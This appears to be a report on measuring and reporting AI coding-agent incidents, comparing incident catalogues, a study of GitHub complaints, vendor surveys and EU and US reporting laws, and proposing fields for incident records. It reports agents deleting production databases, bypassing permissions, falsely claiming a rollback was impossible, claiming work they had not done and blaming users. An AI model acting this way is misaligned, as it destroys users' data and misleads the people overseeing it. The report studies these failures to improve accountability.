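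3. Language models classify each article in a group separately, and the event takes the most common label.
4. Another model writes the title, summary and categories from three articles, which the system picks by the ranking of their outlets.
5. A model compares the new event with the ten most similar entries and merges it with any that match.

The model writes the summary when the event enters the monitor, so the summary will not include a denial published a week later. The system collects further articles for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to appear as a separate event. The OECD also states that it does not verify the accuracy of the news it processes.

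Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry by searching 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, researchers' disclosures, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. For each record, the curators had to retrieve a source and quote a sentence from it verbatim. They held back another 52 leads that lacked such support. They rated 457 records high-confidence and the other 30, which rest on secondary reports, medium-confidence.

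One curator made or settled the initial labels, and a second person, who could see those labels, checked all 487 records. This check could catch mistakes but not measure whether two people working independently would have agreed. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), the catalogue's website, calls the Registry "verified", but the term has a narrow meaning here because, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, a quotation establishes that a source made a claim, not that every detail of the claim is right.

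### The same events in different entries

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) says that Kiro "reportedly" deleted and recreated part of its working environment, and that Amazon disputed this and blamed user error. It dates the event to 15 December 2025 but notes that this is approximate, because the press had placed it only in mid-December.

The entry is less reliable in the fields a researcher would probably count. The editors listed Cost Explorer, the spending dashboard that failed, as one of the AI systems involved. A program also assigned the entry labels, one of which gives "AI" as the main cause without the qualifier "reportedly". In a post about a language-model tool for classifying incidents, the AI Incident Database acknowledged that the tool "still misclassifies some incidents".

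The number of reports in an entry can also overstate the number of original accounts. The editors created the entry on 5 April 2026, about six weeks after the Financial Times story. An early copy, AI Incident Database's *Incidente 1442* (2026), has one report, by The Verge. By August there were five: three news stories that credit the Financial Times, a blogger's post, and Amazon's rebuttal. The Financial Times story is not among them. The five reports probably contain only two original accounts, the newspaper's and Amazon's.

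OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* is much less careful. Its machine-written summary attributes "at least two outages" at AWS to Kiro, which it says "made unauthorized changes to production environments". But the employees had linked the second event to Amazon Q Developer, and Amazon said it happened outside AWS. "Unauthorized" also fits neither side's account, since the employees said that engineers had let Kiro make the changes, and Amazon said that the engineer's permissions were too broad, which means the system allowed them. The summary mentions Amazon's explanation of user error but still describes the tool's autonomous actions as "central to the events". The model that wrote it had three news articles to work from, and they did not contain the evidence needed to settle that dispute.

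According to its entry, the OECD monitor classed the event as an incident because cloud computing is critical infrastructure for many businesses. That is true of cloud computing in general, but the service that failed was a dashboard of customers' spending. A researcher using the monitor to count AI incidents that disrupted critical infrastructure would include this one.

The OECD entry on the March 2026 outages includes AWS, which Amazon says was not involved. The entry omits this denial and Amazon's later denial that AI had written any of the code. The model may have written the summary before Amazon published the second denial, but Amazon published the first on the day of the larger outage.

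Both catalogues also cover the Replit deletion. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered the data with a rollback. In AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, the editors recorded that the agent delayed the recovery by wrongly claiming that a rollback was impossible, but they still described "significant data loss". Kumar and colleagues, whose Registry includes the case, call it "real data loss". A count of data-loss incidents from any of the three would therefore include a case in which the owner recovered the data. Kumar and colleagues considered recording whether harm was reversible, but too few sources covered it.

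Machine-written categories can contain errors that a human editor would probably catch. For example, the OECD entry on PocketOS places the company in the real estate industry, presumably because the model classified "rental" as property rental rather than car rental.

Web searches find no Registry record on Kiro, though an unindexed one may exist. The event seems to qualify for inclusion, since an agent reportedly acted through tools and a service stopped. The curators would probably mark the AI's role as debatable, as they did in 113 other records.

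The AI Incident Database and the Registry are better starting points for documenting a particular incident, because a person has checked each entry and the entry cites its sources. The OECD monitor is useful mainly for finding news coverage, and its summaries should not count as evidence of what happened. An incident's appearance in all three catalogues should not count as three independent confirmations, since all three may rely on the same article.

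### Why 24 percent is not a failure rate

In 336 of the Registry's 487 records, the system used generative AI and the agent itself acted. Kumar and colleagues found realized harm in 81 of these, or 24 percent. Because the records are public disclosures, not runs of an agent, that share depends mostly on how the events became public and does not measure how often agents cause harm.

| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm | Share |
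|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 56 | 44 | 79% |
| Failure with no attacker | 38 | 34 | 89% |
| Vulnerability disclosed by a researcher or vendor | 164 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 78 | 1 | 1% |

Nearly three-quarters of the records are disclosed vulnerabilities and demonstrations, in which researchers normally take care to avoid causing harm. If researchers had published half as many of these, the share of all records with realized harm would have been about 37 percent, even with no change in how agents behaved. One independent research website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of them with realized harm. Excluding that site raises the share to 31 percent, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40 percent.

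The same problem affects comparisons within the Registry. Realized harm occurred in 54 percent of the records on fully autonomous systems and in 8 percent of those on assistants, which act only within a user's request. Autonomy may well increase the risk, but these records cannot show that it does, because the mix of record types differs between the two groups. Disclosures and demonstrations make up 76 of the 83 records on assistants but only 26 of the 59 on fully autonomous systems. Among failures with no attacker, harm occurred in all 4 records on assistants and in 13 of the 16 on fully autonomous systems.

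The Registry's records also contain little about prevention. In 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not show whether a safeguard held or failed, and the curators could not establish in any record which tools the agent had access to. Researchers therefore cannot use the Registry to test the explanations most often given for the Kiro and PocketOS incidents, that the agent had too much access and nobody had to approve its action. Kumar and colleagues point out that people seldom report a safeguard that worked, so even complete records of failures would not show how well safeguards perform.

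The Registry discloses that it was compiled by employees of a company that sells security products for AI agents. The company benefits if agents look dangerous, and its staff decided what to collect and how to label it. The Registry plans a corrections process independent of the company, but this was not running when the data was frozen in September 2026. In its favour, the Registry warns readers not to use it to estimate failure rates or rank vendors, which makes it less useful for marketing.

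### What a user's complaint proves

Many failures never reach a newspaper or a security advisory, but users report them on GitHub, where many software makers keep a public issue list. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, collected 16,586 issues from the pages of 13 coding models and tools, including Claude Code. They left out six agent frameworks because most of their issues concerned matters such as interface bugs. Three language models voted on which issues described a safety failure, leaving 789. Three people then read these and kept 547, excluding set-up errors, feature requests, and ordinary bugs with no wider effect.

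To classify the issues, the first author drafted categories from the research literature and 118 of the issues. Two more annotators trained on 100 issues, then independently coded sets of 30 and 39. Their agreement with the first author was 0.93 and 1.00 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The three annotators then coded the rest and discussed each disagreement until they reached a consensus. The high agreement is evidence that they applied the categories consistently, but it doesn't show that the complaints were true.

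An issue could fall into several categories. The most common problem, found in 221 issues, was that the agent broke an explicit instruction. Destructive operations were involved in 134 issues, and the agent bypassed permissions in 100. In 86, the agent claimed to have done something but there was no evidence that it had, which fits the experiments in which agents left damage out of their reports.

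Al Hasan and Biswas rated severity from 1 (a trivial matter of style) to 5 (immediate and irreversible harm). They rated 176 issues as 4 and 150 as 5, so about 60 percent were high or critical. People rarely complain publicly about minor mistakes such as a badly named variable, and the authors recognize that issue trackers favour severe, visible failures. The 60 percent figure therefore can't be applied to agents' mistakes in general.

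The ratings also depend on what the user wrote. In one case rated critical, a developer reported that Claude Code had set up a database in Microsoft's cloud costing $375 a month for 35 megabytes of data. The developer said they noticed six months later, after spending $2,400. The post alone shows only that a user made this complaint on a certain date. The bills would confirm the amount, and the session transcript would show whether the developer had asked for something cheaper.

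Issues often include evidence as well as a complaint, and the quality of that evidence varies. A copied command with its output, or a list of the lines that changed, can be good evidence that an agent acted. An agent's explanation, such as the reply Crane published, is much weaker. Al Hasan and Biswas nevertheless illustrate one cause of failure by quoting an agent that wrote, "I tried to blame the user instead of admitting I broke it."

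Some of the 547 cases may not have caused the harm that the study assigns to them. As an example of lost functionality, Al Hasan and Biswas cite an issue in which an agent relied on an outdated file and proposed to replace a working login system. The user called this a "near-disaster" in the issue's title, and the quoted text describes only what the agent would have broken. Several other examples concern files on a developer's own computer. The study is good evidence that users have many kinds of trouble with coding agents, but 547 is not a count of production incidents.

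Bug fixing and system configuration account for over 65 percent of the issues. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the risk of catastrophic failure "scales directly with environmental autonomy", meaning the agent's freedom to change things, but they acknowledge that they cannot estimate the probability of failure for each task. If developers mostly ask agents to fix bugs, most complaints will be about fixing bugs, even if it is no riskier than writing documentation. Comparisons between products need the same caution. Many of the issues concern Claude Code, which Al Hasan and Biswas attribute to its popularity and its busy issue tracker. A company that handled complaints by private email would hardly appear in such a study, even if its agent failed often.

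### The survey behind "four in five"

In October 2026, the news site LeadDev reported that four in five organizations had experienced outages as a result of AI code (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *AI code causes real world production outages*). The figure comes from a July and August survey from Undo, a company that sells debugging software. The 300 respondents were senior leaders of engineering teams, all at large companies in the US or the UK that build complex, mission-critical software. Of these leaders, 81 percent said that in the previous six months their organization had suffered "a production incident or service outage" that they considered "linked to its use of AI-coding tools".

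The article's summary overstates this finding in two ways. It changes "a production incident or service outage" to "outages", although an incident can also be a slow page or a wrong price. It also changes "linked to its use of AI-coding tools" to "as a result of AI code", although the original phrase also covers an agent that deletes something and an engineer who follows an AI tool's bad advice. Amazon's incident with the outdated wiki would count under the survey's wording, even though Amazon insists that AI wrote none of the code.

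The respondents may also have been wrong about the cause. A senior manager usually hears about an incident from other people and may not know how anyone traced it to an AI tool. In the same survey, 93 percent of the leaders said that an AI hallucination, a confident but false output, had led to an incorrect diagnosis of an issue's root cause. If AI tools often mislead investigators, managers may have linked some incidents to AI that had other causes and overlooked some that involved AI.

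Even if every answer was correct, 81 percent is the share of organizations with at least one incident, which depends heavily on how much they use the tools. Suppose that each AI-assisted change has the same small probability *p* of causing an incident, and that an organization makes *n* such changes in six months. If the changes are independent, the probability of at least one incident is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

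The chance of at least one incident is 81 percent for 10,000 changes if one in 6,000 causes an incident, and also for 500 changes if one in 300 does. The survey result is therefore consistent with tools whose incident rates differ twentyfold. Large companies with complex software make many changes, so a high figure was likely even if the tools were fairly safe. The published results don't include a comparable figure for code that people wrote without AI, and that figure might have been just as high.

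Other vendors have published similar numbers. The polling firm Censuswide surveyed 500 US engineers and engineering leaders in March 2026 for Qodo's *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident*. In New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report*, 78 percent of respondents reported more incidents once AI-generated code was in use. Lightrun's *The State of AI-Powered Engineering 2026*, based on a survey of 200 leaders responsible for running software, reports that 43 percent of AI-generated code needs manual debugging in production.

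Qodo sells tools for reviewing code, New Relic sells monitoring, and Lightrun sells tools for debugging live software. Each survey found a problem that its sponsor's product is meant to solve. This can bias the published findings even if the companies invented nothing, because a sponsor chooses the questions, the respondents and the results to promote. The Undo and Qodo surveys agree well enough to make it likely that most large companies have had an incident that their engineers associate with AI. They are not evidence that AI causes more incidents per change than people do.

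### Rising counts and falling rates

To find out whether agents are becoming safer, a researcher needs the number of runs as well as the number of incidents. With invented figures, the two can point in opposite directions:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs with access to production | 1 million | 10 million |
| Runs that caused harm | 50 | 200 |
| Harmful runs per million | 50 | 20 |
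| Share of harmful runs that a catalogue records | 10% | 50% |
| Catalogue entries | 5 | 100 |

Harmful runs quadrupled in this example, so the public was right to notice more of them, but each run became 60 percent less likely to cause harm. Someone who had only the catalogue would see a twentyfold increase, most of it from heavier use and better reporting. A catalogue could also shrink while agents were getting worse, if companies became more secretive.

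Real catalogues have the same weakness. The AI Incident Database added 108 incident IDs between November 2025 and January 2026 and 109 in the following three months, according to Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*. From May to July, it added 148 (incidents 1471 to 1618), a rise of more than a third, but the IDs cover every kind of AI harm, including deepfakes and rent-setting software. The counts also depend on when editors created the records, and Atherton warns that the events did not all happen within the same three months. For example, the Kiro interruption happened in December but is in the batch for February to April.

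The OECD monitor had listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards by 5 December 2026. The OECD observes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news, so the direction of the trend depends on the denominator. The falling share does not measure safety, because the denominator is news coverage rather than use of AI. For example, the share would fall if newspapers wrote more about AI companies' stock prices.

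Aviation has a more suitable denominator, the passenger mile. The AI Incident Database notes that air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. However, Kumar and colleagues cite NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary reports from people in aviation and states that they cannot be used to estimate how often problems occur. The reports are still useful for learning what goes wrong, which is also the best use of the AI catalogues.

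Some software companies publish rates with a known denominator. O'Reilly reports that CircleCI, whose service automatically builds and tests code, analysed 28 million runs of its customers' pipelines. The number of runs had risen by 59 percent, and the share of builds that succeeded had fallen to 70.8 percent, a five-year low. Because this is a share of all builds, more activity alone cannot explain the fall. But a failed build usually stops faulty code before it reaches production, and the figures do not separate code written by AI from code written by people.

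Companies that make coding agents could count sessions, and AWS could count the requests that pass through its servers for agents. Both counts would be incomplete because agents can run on a developer's computer and send requests with the ordinary command-line program. Someone would also have to find out how many of those sessions caused harm, including harm that a customer repaired without telling anyone.

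## Reports owed to regulators

Legal reporting duties could capture some incidents that catalogues miss, because a company would have to tell an authority about an outage even if no journalist had heard of it. Several laws in the European Union and the United States create such duties. As of December 2026, however, the duties most likely to apply to an ordinary outage do not require a company to disclose whether an AI agent acted, or which model and permissions it had.

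| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadlines | Publication | Item on the agent, model or permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 (EU) | Mostly medium-sized and large companies in listed sectors | Severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | 24 hours, 72 hours, one month | If an authority decides the public should know | None |
| DORA (EU) | Financial companies | A critical service affected, plus further thresholds | 4 hours after classification, then 72 hours, then one month | Goes to the supervisor | None |
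| AI Act, Article 73 (EU) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death, serious harm or comparable damage | 2 to 15 days | Goes to a national authority | The AI system; permissions uncertain |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of the largest AI models | Catastrophic harm and a few related events | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Yearly anonymized summary | Only whether the incident involved internal use of a model |
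| CIRCIA (US) | Critical infrastructure companies | Substantial cyber incident | 72 hours; 24 hours for ransom payments | Exempt from public-records requests | None in the Act; final rule pending in September 2026 |

### Disrupted services: NIS2

The broadest duty comes from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), known as NIS2, which member states apply through their own laws. It defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. The definition doesn't require an attacker, so a company whose own agent deletes a live database has had an incident. The sectors listed in the directive include cloud providers and online marketplaces.

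A company must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, stating whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it must send a fuller notification with a first assessment of severity and impact. A final report is due a month after that notification, with a detailed description of the incident, its likely root cause and the repairs.

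For cloud providers, marketplaces and some other digital services, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) defines "significant" with numbers. Any of these companies must report an incident that causes, or could cause, a direct loss above €500,000 or 5 percent of its annual turnover, whichever is lower. Lost revenue, overtime and compensation all count. A cloud provider must also report in either of these cases:

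- A service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes.
- Its availability is limited for more than an hour, for over 5 percent of its users in the EU or over a million of them, whichever number is smaller.

Marketplaces have the same user threshold but no minimum duration.

Smaller incidents count as one significant incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together exceed the loss threshold. This rule could matter for coding agents, which may repeat a mistake. But the company is the first to decide what the root cause was. If it attributes one deletion to user error and the next to a misconfigured role, it may treat them as unrelated even though the same agent carried out both.

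The deadlines start when the company, after an initial assessment, is reasonably certain that a significant incident has occurred. The European Commission lists media organizations among the outside sources whose information should prompt this assessment, so a press report based on unnamed employees could trigger it.

The public may never hear of the report. If disclosure is in the public interest, a national authority can inform the public or require the company to do so, but it must consult the company first. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, receives anonymized summaries every three months.

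NIS2 does not list AI involvement among the required contents of an incident report. A company could give the root cause as "misconfigured access controls", which is how Amazon explained the Kiro interruption, and the authority might not learn that an AI agent had used that access.

### Financial companies: DORA

Banks, insurers and other financial companies report under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) classes an incident as major if it affects a critical service and either involves a malicious intrusion or meets at least two further thresholds. An incident meets one threshold if it affects more than 10 percent of the service's clients, or more than 100,000 of them. It meets another if it lasts more than 24 hours, or if a service supporting a critical function is down for more than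 two hours. Media coverage is enough to meet the threshold for reputational impact. A three-hour failure of a bank's payment system would therefore be a major incident if a newspaper reported it, even if it met no other thresholds.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* sets the deadlines for reporting major incidents. The company must send a first notification within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and normally no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first notification, and a final report within a month of the latest intermediate one. The reports go to the company's supervisor, and the regulation does not provide for publishing them.

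DORA's form is the most detailed of those in force. The template in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/302* (2025) has 76 fields, including fields for downtime, affected transactions, data losses, root causes and costs. None is for an AI agent, its model or its permissions. The five main categories of root cause are malicious actions, process failure, system failure, human error and external events, and a company can select several. More detailed options include change management, backup and restore, and identity and access management.

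Suppose a bank's agent deletes a payment system using a role with too many permissions, after an engineer approves the command without reading it. The bank could select human error, identity and access management, and change management. All three would be accurate, but none would show that an agent was involved. One free-text field requires the sequence of events and all the primary factors, so a bank that left out the agent there might be breaking the rule that reports must be complete. But to count incidents involving agents, a supervisor would have to read every free-text answer, and could not be sure that every bank had mentioned an agent's involvement.

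Smaller companies usually fall outside both NIS2 and DORA, but the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies whatever a company's size. Under the GDPR, the accidental loss of personal data is a breach, which the company must report within 72 hours unless it is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. An EU business that lost its customers' bookings, as PocketOS did, could owe a report. The GDPR's list of what a report must contain has no item on AI either.

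### Laws about AI

Article 73 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a general duty to report AI incidents, but it covers only "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components of critical infrastructure. The provider (the company that develops the system or has it developed) must report serious incidents to a national market surveillance authority. An incident is serious if it leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The general deadline is 15 days, shortened to 10 for a death and two for disrupted infrastructure.

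A general-purpose coding agent is not normally a high-risk system, though one sold to manage the safety of an electricity grid might be. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date for Article 73. In July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the EU published an amending law that extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Because Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, it will probably have little practical effect before those dates, even if the amendment did not postpone the article itself.

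A report under Article 73 would at least have to concern a particular AI system, so the authority would know that AI was involved. But the authority might not learn what permissions an agent had, because the provider writes the report and the customer usually sets the permissions.

Article 55 of the AI Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The same definition of a serious incident applies, so most outages would not qualify here either.

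California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Four kinds of event qualify:

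- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

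A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped make a weapon of mass destruction, escaped the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight. An agent that deletes a database while trying to do its task would almost never qualify, however expensive the damage.

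The state's reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model. The last item could show that a developer's own staff were using the model, but the law does not require the form to cover the model's permissions or who approved its actions. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office must publish anonymized totals every year from 2027, unless publication would compromise matters such as trade secrets or public safety.

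### US cyber incident reporting

In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require companies in 16 sectors to report substantial incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The requirement takes effect only with CISA's final rule. In July, Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reported the agency's target, but in September, Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) still described the rule as forthcoming.

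CIRCIA is poorly suited to coding agents' mistakes. Congress defined a cyber incident as an occurrence that jeopardizes information or a system "without lawful authority". An agent using credentials that its company supplied probably has that authority, although a lawyer might argue that it exceeded what the company had allowed. The details that the Act requires in a report are mostly about attackers and the weaknesses they exploited, and none are about AI agents. The Act also exempts the reports from federal freedom-of-information requests.

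### Two outages under these rules

The reports a company owes regulators after an outage in the EU depend heavily on the type of company, as two hypothetical cases show. In the first, which resembles the Kiro interruption, a coding agent deletes the environment behind a large cloud provider's cost-reporting tool, and customers in one region cannot use the tool for 13 hours.

The cloud provider falls under NIS2, but it is uncertain whether it must report the outage. NIS2 defines a cloud service as on-demand access to shared computing resources, which describes servers and storage better than a tool that charts spending. The tool is more naturally a feature of the larger service, and the European Commission treats a missing feature as limited availability. Because the outage lasted well over an hour, the duty to report would then depend on how many users it affected. If an authority instead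 regarded the tool as a cloud service in its own right and its regional loss as complete unavailability, the provider would have passed the 30-minute limit early in the outage.

If the provider has 400,000 users in the EU, the threshold is 5 percent, or 20,000. The provider must report if 60,000 of them use the affected region, but not if only 12,000 do. It must count both the customers whose contracts give them access and the people who use the service through business customers. The absence of customer inquiries, which Amazon cited in its own case, would therefore not excuse the provider. Calling the agent's work maintenance would not help either, because the exemption covers only scheduled interruptions and the planned consequences of scheduled maintenance. Losses are unlikely to reach the €500,000 threshold, because customers can keep buying computing power without seeing a chart of their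 spending.

The second outage resembles the one at Amazon's store on 5 March. An agent changes the payment page of a large online retailer, and customers cannot check out for six hours. If the retailer also lets other traders sell through its site, it runs an online marketplace and has to report the outage, because checkout is a feature of the marketplace, its loss affects far more than 5 percent of users, and no minimum duration applies. The lost sales would probably also exceed €500,000.

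If the retailer sells only its own goods, it probably has no duty under NIS2. The directive does not list retailers, although a supermarket group with a wholesale food business might be covered through that business. Two companies of equal size could therefore have the same agent make the same mistake, with the same effect on shoppers, and only one would have to report it. The other could report it voluntarily, as NIS2 allows any organization to do.

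The remaining rules would add little. DORA would apply to the second outage only if a regulated financial company, such as the retailer's own payment business, had a major incident of its own. A bank that couldn't see its cloud spending during the first outage would be unlikely to consider that view a critical service. Neither outage would be a serious incident under the AI Act or come close to SB 53's thresholds, and CIRCIA, a US law, would be unlikely to cover them even if they happened in the United States.

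When NIS2 requires a report, it does so whether an agent or a person ran the command. An authority could receive complete reports on both outages and still be unable to tell how many of that year's incidents involved agents.

### The case for mandatory reports

California's legislature found in SB 53 that voluntary reporting by AI developers was neither consistent enough nor sufficient to protect the public, and that the government needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". An analysis for the California State Assembly adds that the reporting mechanism should ensure that severe events are tracked and addressed in time. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* lists similar aims for Article 73, including early warning for authorities and accountability for providers.

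These arguments concern catastrophic or high-risk uses, but much of the reasoning also applies to ordinary outages. In the Kiro case, an authority could have required Amazon to say whether the agent sent the command and whether anyone had approved it. The authority could also notice a pattern that no single company can see. If three cloud customers report within a month that an agent deleted a volume and its backups with one request, the authority can warn other customers.

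A compulsory report would also be better evidence than a press statement. DORA requires reports to be complete and accurate, and a company risks more by misleading its supervisor than by posting a loosely worded statement on X. If Microsoft had told a regulator, in answer to a direct question, that AI had not written the faulty July update, that would be stronger evidence than its general public denial. If the regulator did not ask, a report that does not mention AI cannot be read as a denial.

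Mandatory reporting would give the authority a fuller count of harmful incidents, but still no denominator from which to calculate a failure rate.

### Burden and definitions

Companies object that reporting takes time and produces more reports than an authority can use. Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* summarizes the complaints about CIRCIA's draft rule. Commenters said the rule covered too many companies, required sensitive information from victims and would flood CISA with reports of low-impact incidents. A duty to report every mistake by a coding agent would produce far more low-impact reports, since agents constantly break things on developers' own computers.

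European law partly addresses this objection by requiring reports in stages. *NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110* states that reporting should not divert a company's resources from handling the incident. Under DORA, the first notification includes only 10 of the 61 fields about the incident itself. Questions about an agent could wait for the final report, by which time engineers should have found the session and the relevant logs. Thresholds based on harm would exclude trivial mistakes, but also near misses that other companies might have learned from.

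Defining a reportable incident is a harder problem. DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism of the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, because many of its terms are vague or undefined. "Caused by an AI agent" would be even harder to apply. It is unclear whether the phrase would cover the Amazon incident in which an engineer followed bad advice from an AI tool, and a company that wanted to avoid reporting could argue that a person's mistake was the real cause.

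An authority can avoid much of this difficulty by keeping the existing reporting trigger and adding a question about AI involvement. A company already required to report an outage would state whether an AI system acted, gave advice or wrote the code, and could answer "unknown". It could not avoid reporting by disputing the cause, and the authority would not have to settle causation before collecting the facts.

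### Duplicate regimes

Companies may already have to report the same incident to several authorities. A table by the law firm Taylor Wessing lists parallel EU reporting duties, including separate rules for telecommunications companies and for companies under NIS2. In *Duplicate ICT Incident Reporting*, a question submitted to the European Banking Authority, a financial industry association asked whether large banks must report incidents to the European Central Bank through its own system as well as under DORA. A bank whose agent erased customers' records could also owe a report to a data protection authority. A separate reporting regime for AI would add another form and deadline during the same emergency.

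Lawmakers have reduced some of the overlap. NIS2 gives way to sector-specific EU laws with at least equivalent requirements, and SB 53 lets California accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is equivalent or stricter. Overlap is a good reason not to create a separate regime for coding agents, but a much weaker reason not to add a few fields to the NIS2 and DORA reports that companies already have to write.

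### Legal exposure and candour

The third objection is that compulsory reports may make companies less honest with themselves. If a customer's lawyer might read the report, the company's own lawyers will want to control the investigation, and engineers may write down less, which Allspaw's blameless reviews are meant to prevent.

NIS2 provides that "the mere act of notification" must not increase a company's liability. Customers can still sue over the deletion itself, however, and NIS2 does not guarantee that the report will stay out of court. CIRCIA goes further by barring lawsuits based solely on the submission of a report and keeping the report out of evidence. Such rules should make companies more willing to describe an agent's actions frankly.

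LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the public may be unable to see the incident reports companies make under the law, and that it is unclear what will follow from them. If a regulator kept an agent-related report confidential, journalists and customers would know no more than they do now, and outside researchers could not check whether the regulator had understood it.

A compromise is to keep each report confidential and publish the totals. ENISA already receives anonymized NIS2 data. If that data included a field for the AI's role, ENISA could learn how many significant incidents involved an agent, how many of those agents had permission to delete production data, and how often a person had approved the action. National authorities could use their existing power to disclose more in cases of wide public interest. Companies would lose little, since the totals would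 not identify them, and the public would get figures that do not depend on which incidents leaked.

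## What a systematic incident record should contain

ENISA could publish useful totals of agent incidents only if companies described them in the same terms. The forms companies now file have no field for an agent's permissions or the name of whoever approved its action, and catalogues leave most of these details blank. A better record would have two layers, one for the facts of the event and one for the evidence behind each fact. Many of the errors in the coverage of Kiro, Replit and PocketOS arose because someone merged details that belong in separate fields, such as the initial loss and the final loss.

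### The facts of the event

| Field | What to enter | Dispute or error it would have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A permanent number and links to related records | Readers confusing the Kiro interruption with the AWS outage of October 2025 |
| Dates | Event, discovery and disclosure, in one time zone | TechRepublic moving Grigorev's February deletion to March |
| Extent | Service, region, duration and users affected | Futurism's "internet outages" for one dashboard in one region |
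| Software | Agent, model, version and connected tools | PC Gamer blaming Kiro for an incident that involved Amazon Q Developer |
| Task | The instruction and any limits in it | Doubt about whether PocketOS's agent had any reason to delete something |
| Access | The role, and the permission that the action needed | The argument over what Crane's token could do |
| Approval | The steps in force, and who approved what | Amazon describing Kiro's default settings instead of the actual ones |
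| Action | The exact command, its target, time and result | Uncertainty about which command deleted Lemkin's database |
| Causal role | Acted, advised, wrote code, merely present, or unknown | Headlines about AI-written code after Amazon's March outages |
| Harm and recovery | First loss, final loss, what restored the data and when | Catalogues listing Replit's recovered data as lost |
| Contributing conditions | Each condition, with a but-for answer | The choice between "user error" and "AI error" |
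| Repairs | Each repair, with its date and status | Confusion over whether Amazon had adopted a rule or only proposed it |

When an incident's date is approximate, the record should give the earliest and latest possible days. The AI Incident Database gives an approximate date of 15 December 2025 for the Kiro incident, but someone who downloads the dates without the editors' notes will take it as exact.

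When a record gives a duration, it should also say who measured it and what had stopped. Redmond put one email outage at 18 hours and Microsoft put it at 24, and both figures were reasonable. Reporters turned Crane's "30+ hours" into the length of an outage by leaving out the words that explained what he had been waiting for.

The approval field should record whether the product had an approval step, whether it was switched on, whether it produced a prompt, and who answered. Amazon addressed only the first of these when it said that Kiro asks for authorization by default. In their Registry, Kumar and colleagues sensibly code the authority an agent exercised in the incident rather than the maximum its maker advertises.

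The compiler should list each contributing condition and answer "yes", "no" or "unknown" to whether the harm would have happened without it. A company and its critics could accept the same list while disagreeing about who deserves blame. The list should also show the order of events. At DataTalks.Club, for example, `terraform destroy` deleted the live platform because the agent had already replaced the current state file with the old one.

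Each repair in the record needs a status because companies announce plans that they later change. The labels "proposed", "in force" and "tested" would be enough. The senior approval that Treadwell reportedly described for AI-assisted changes at Amazon would have stayed at "proposed".

### The evidence for each fact

Each claim in a record needs its own source, because a single list of links at the bottom does not show which source supports which claim. Railway, for example, could confirm the deletion at PocketOS but not the agent's reasons. Each citation should include a note on how the source knows the fact, what it stands to gain, and whether it relies on another source already in the record.

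When sources disagree, the record should keep both versions. Security Force Monitor, a research project on police and armed forces, gives every claim in its data a status, such as "accepted" or "conflict". In its handbook, "conflict" means that a review of the citations found the claim to be false. Incident records also need a "disputed" label for claims that nobody has yet been able to settle.

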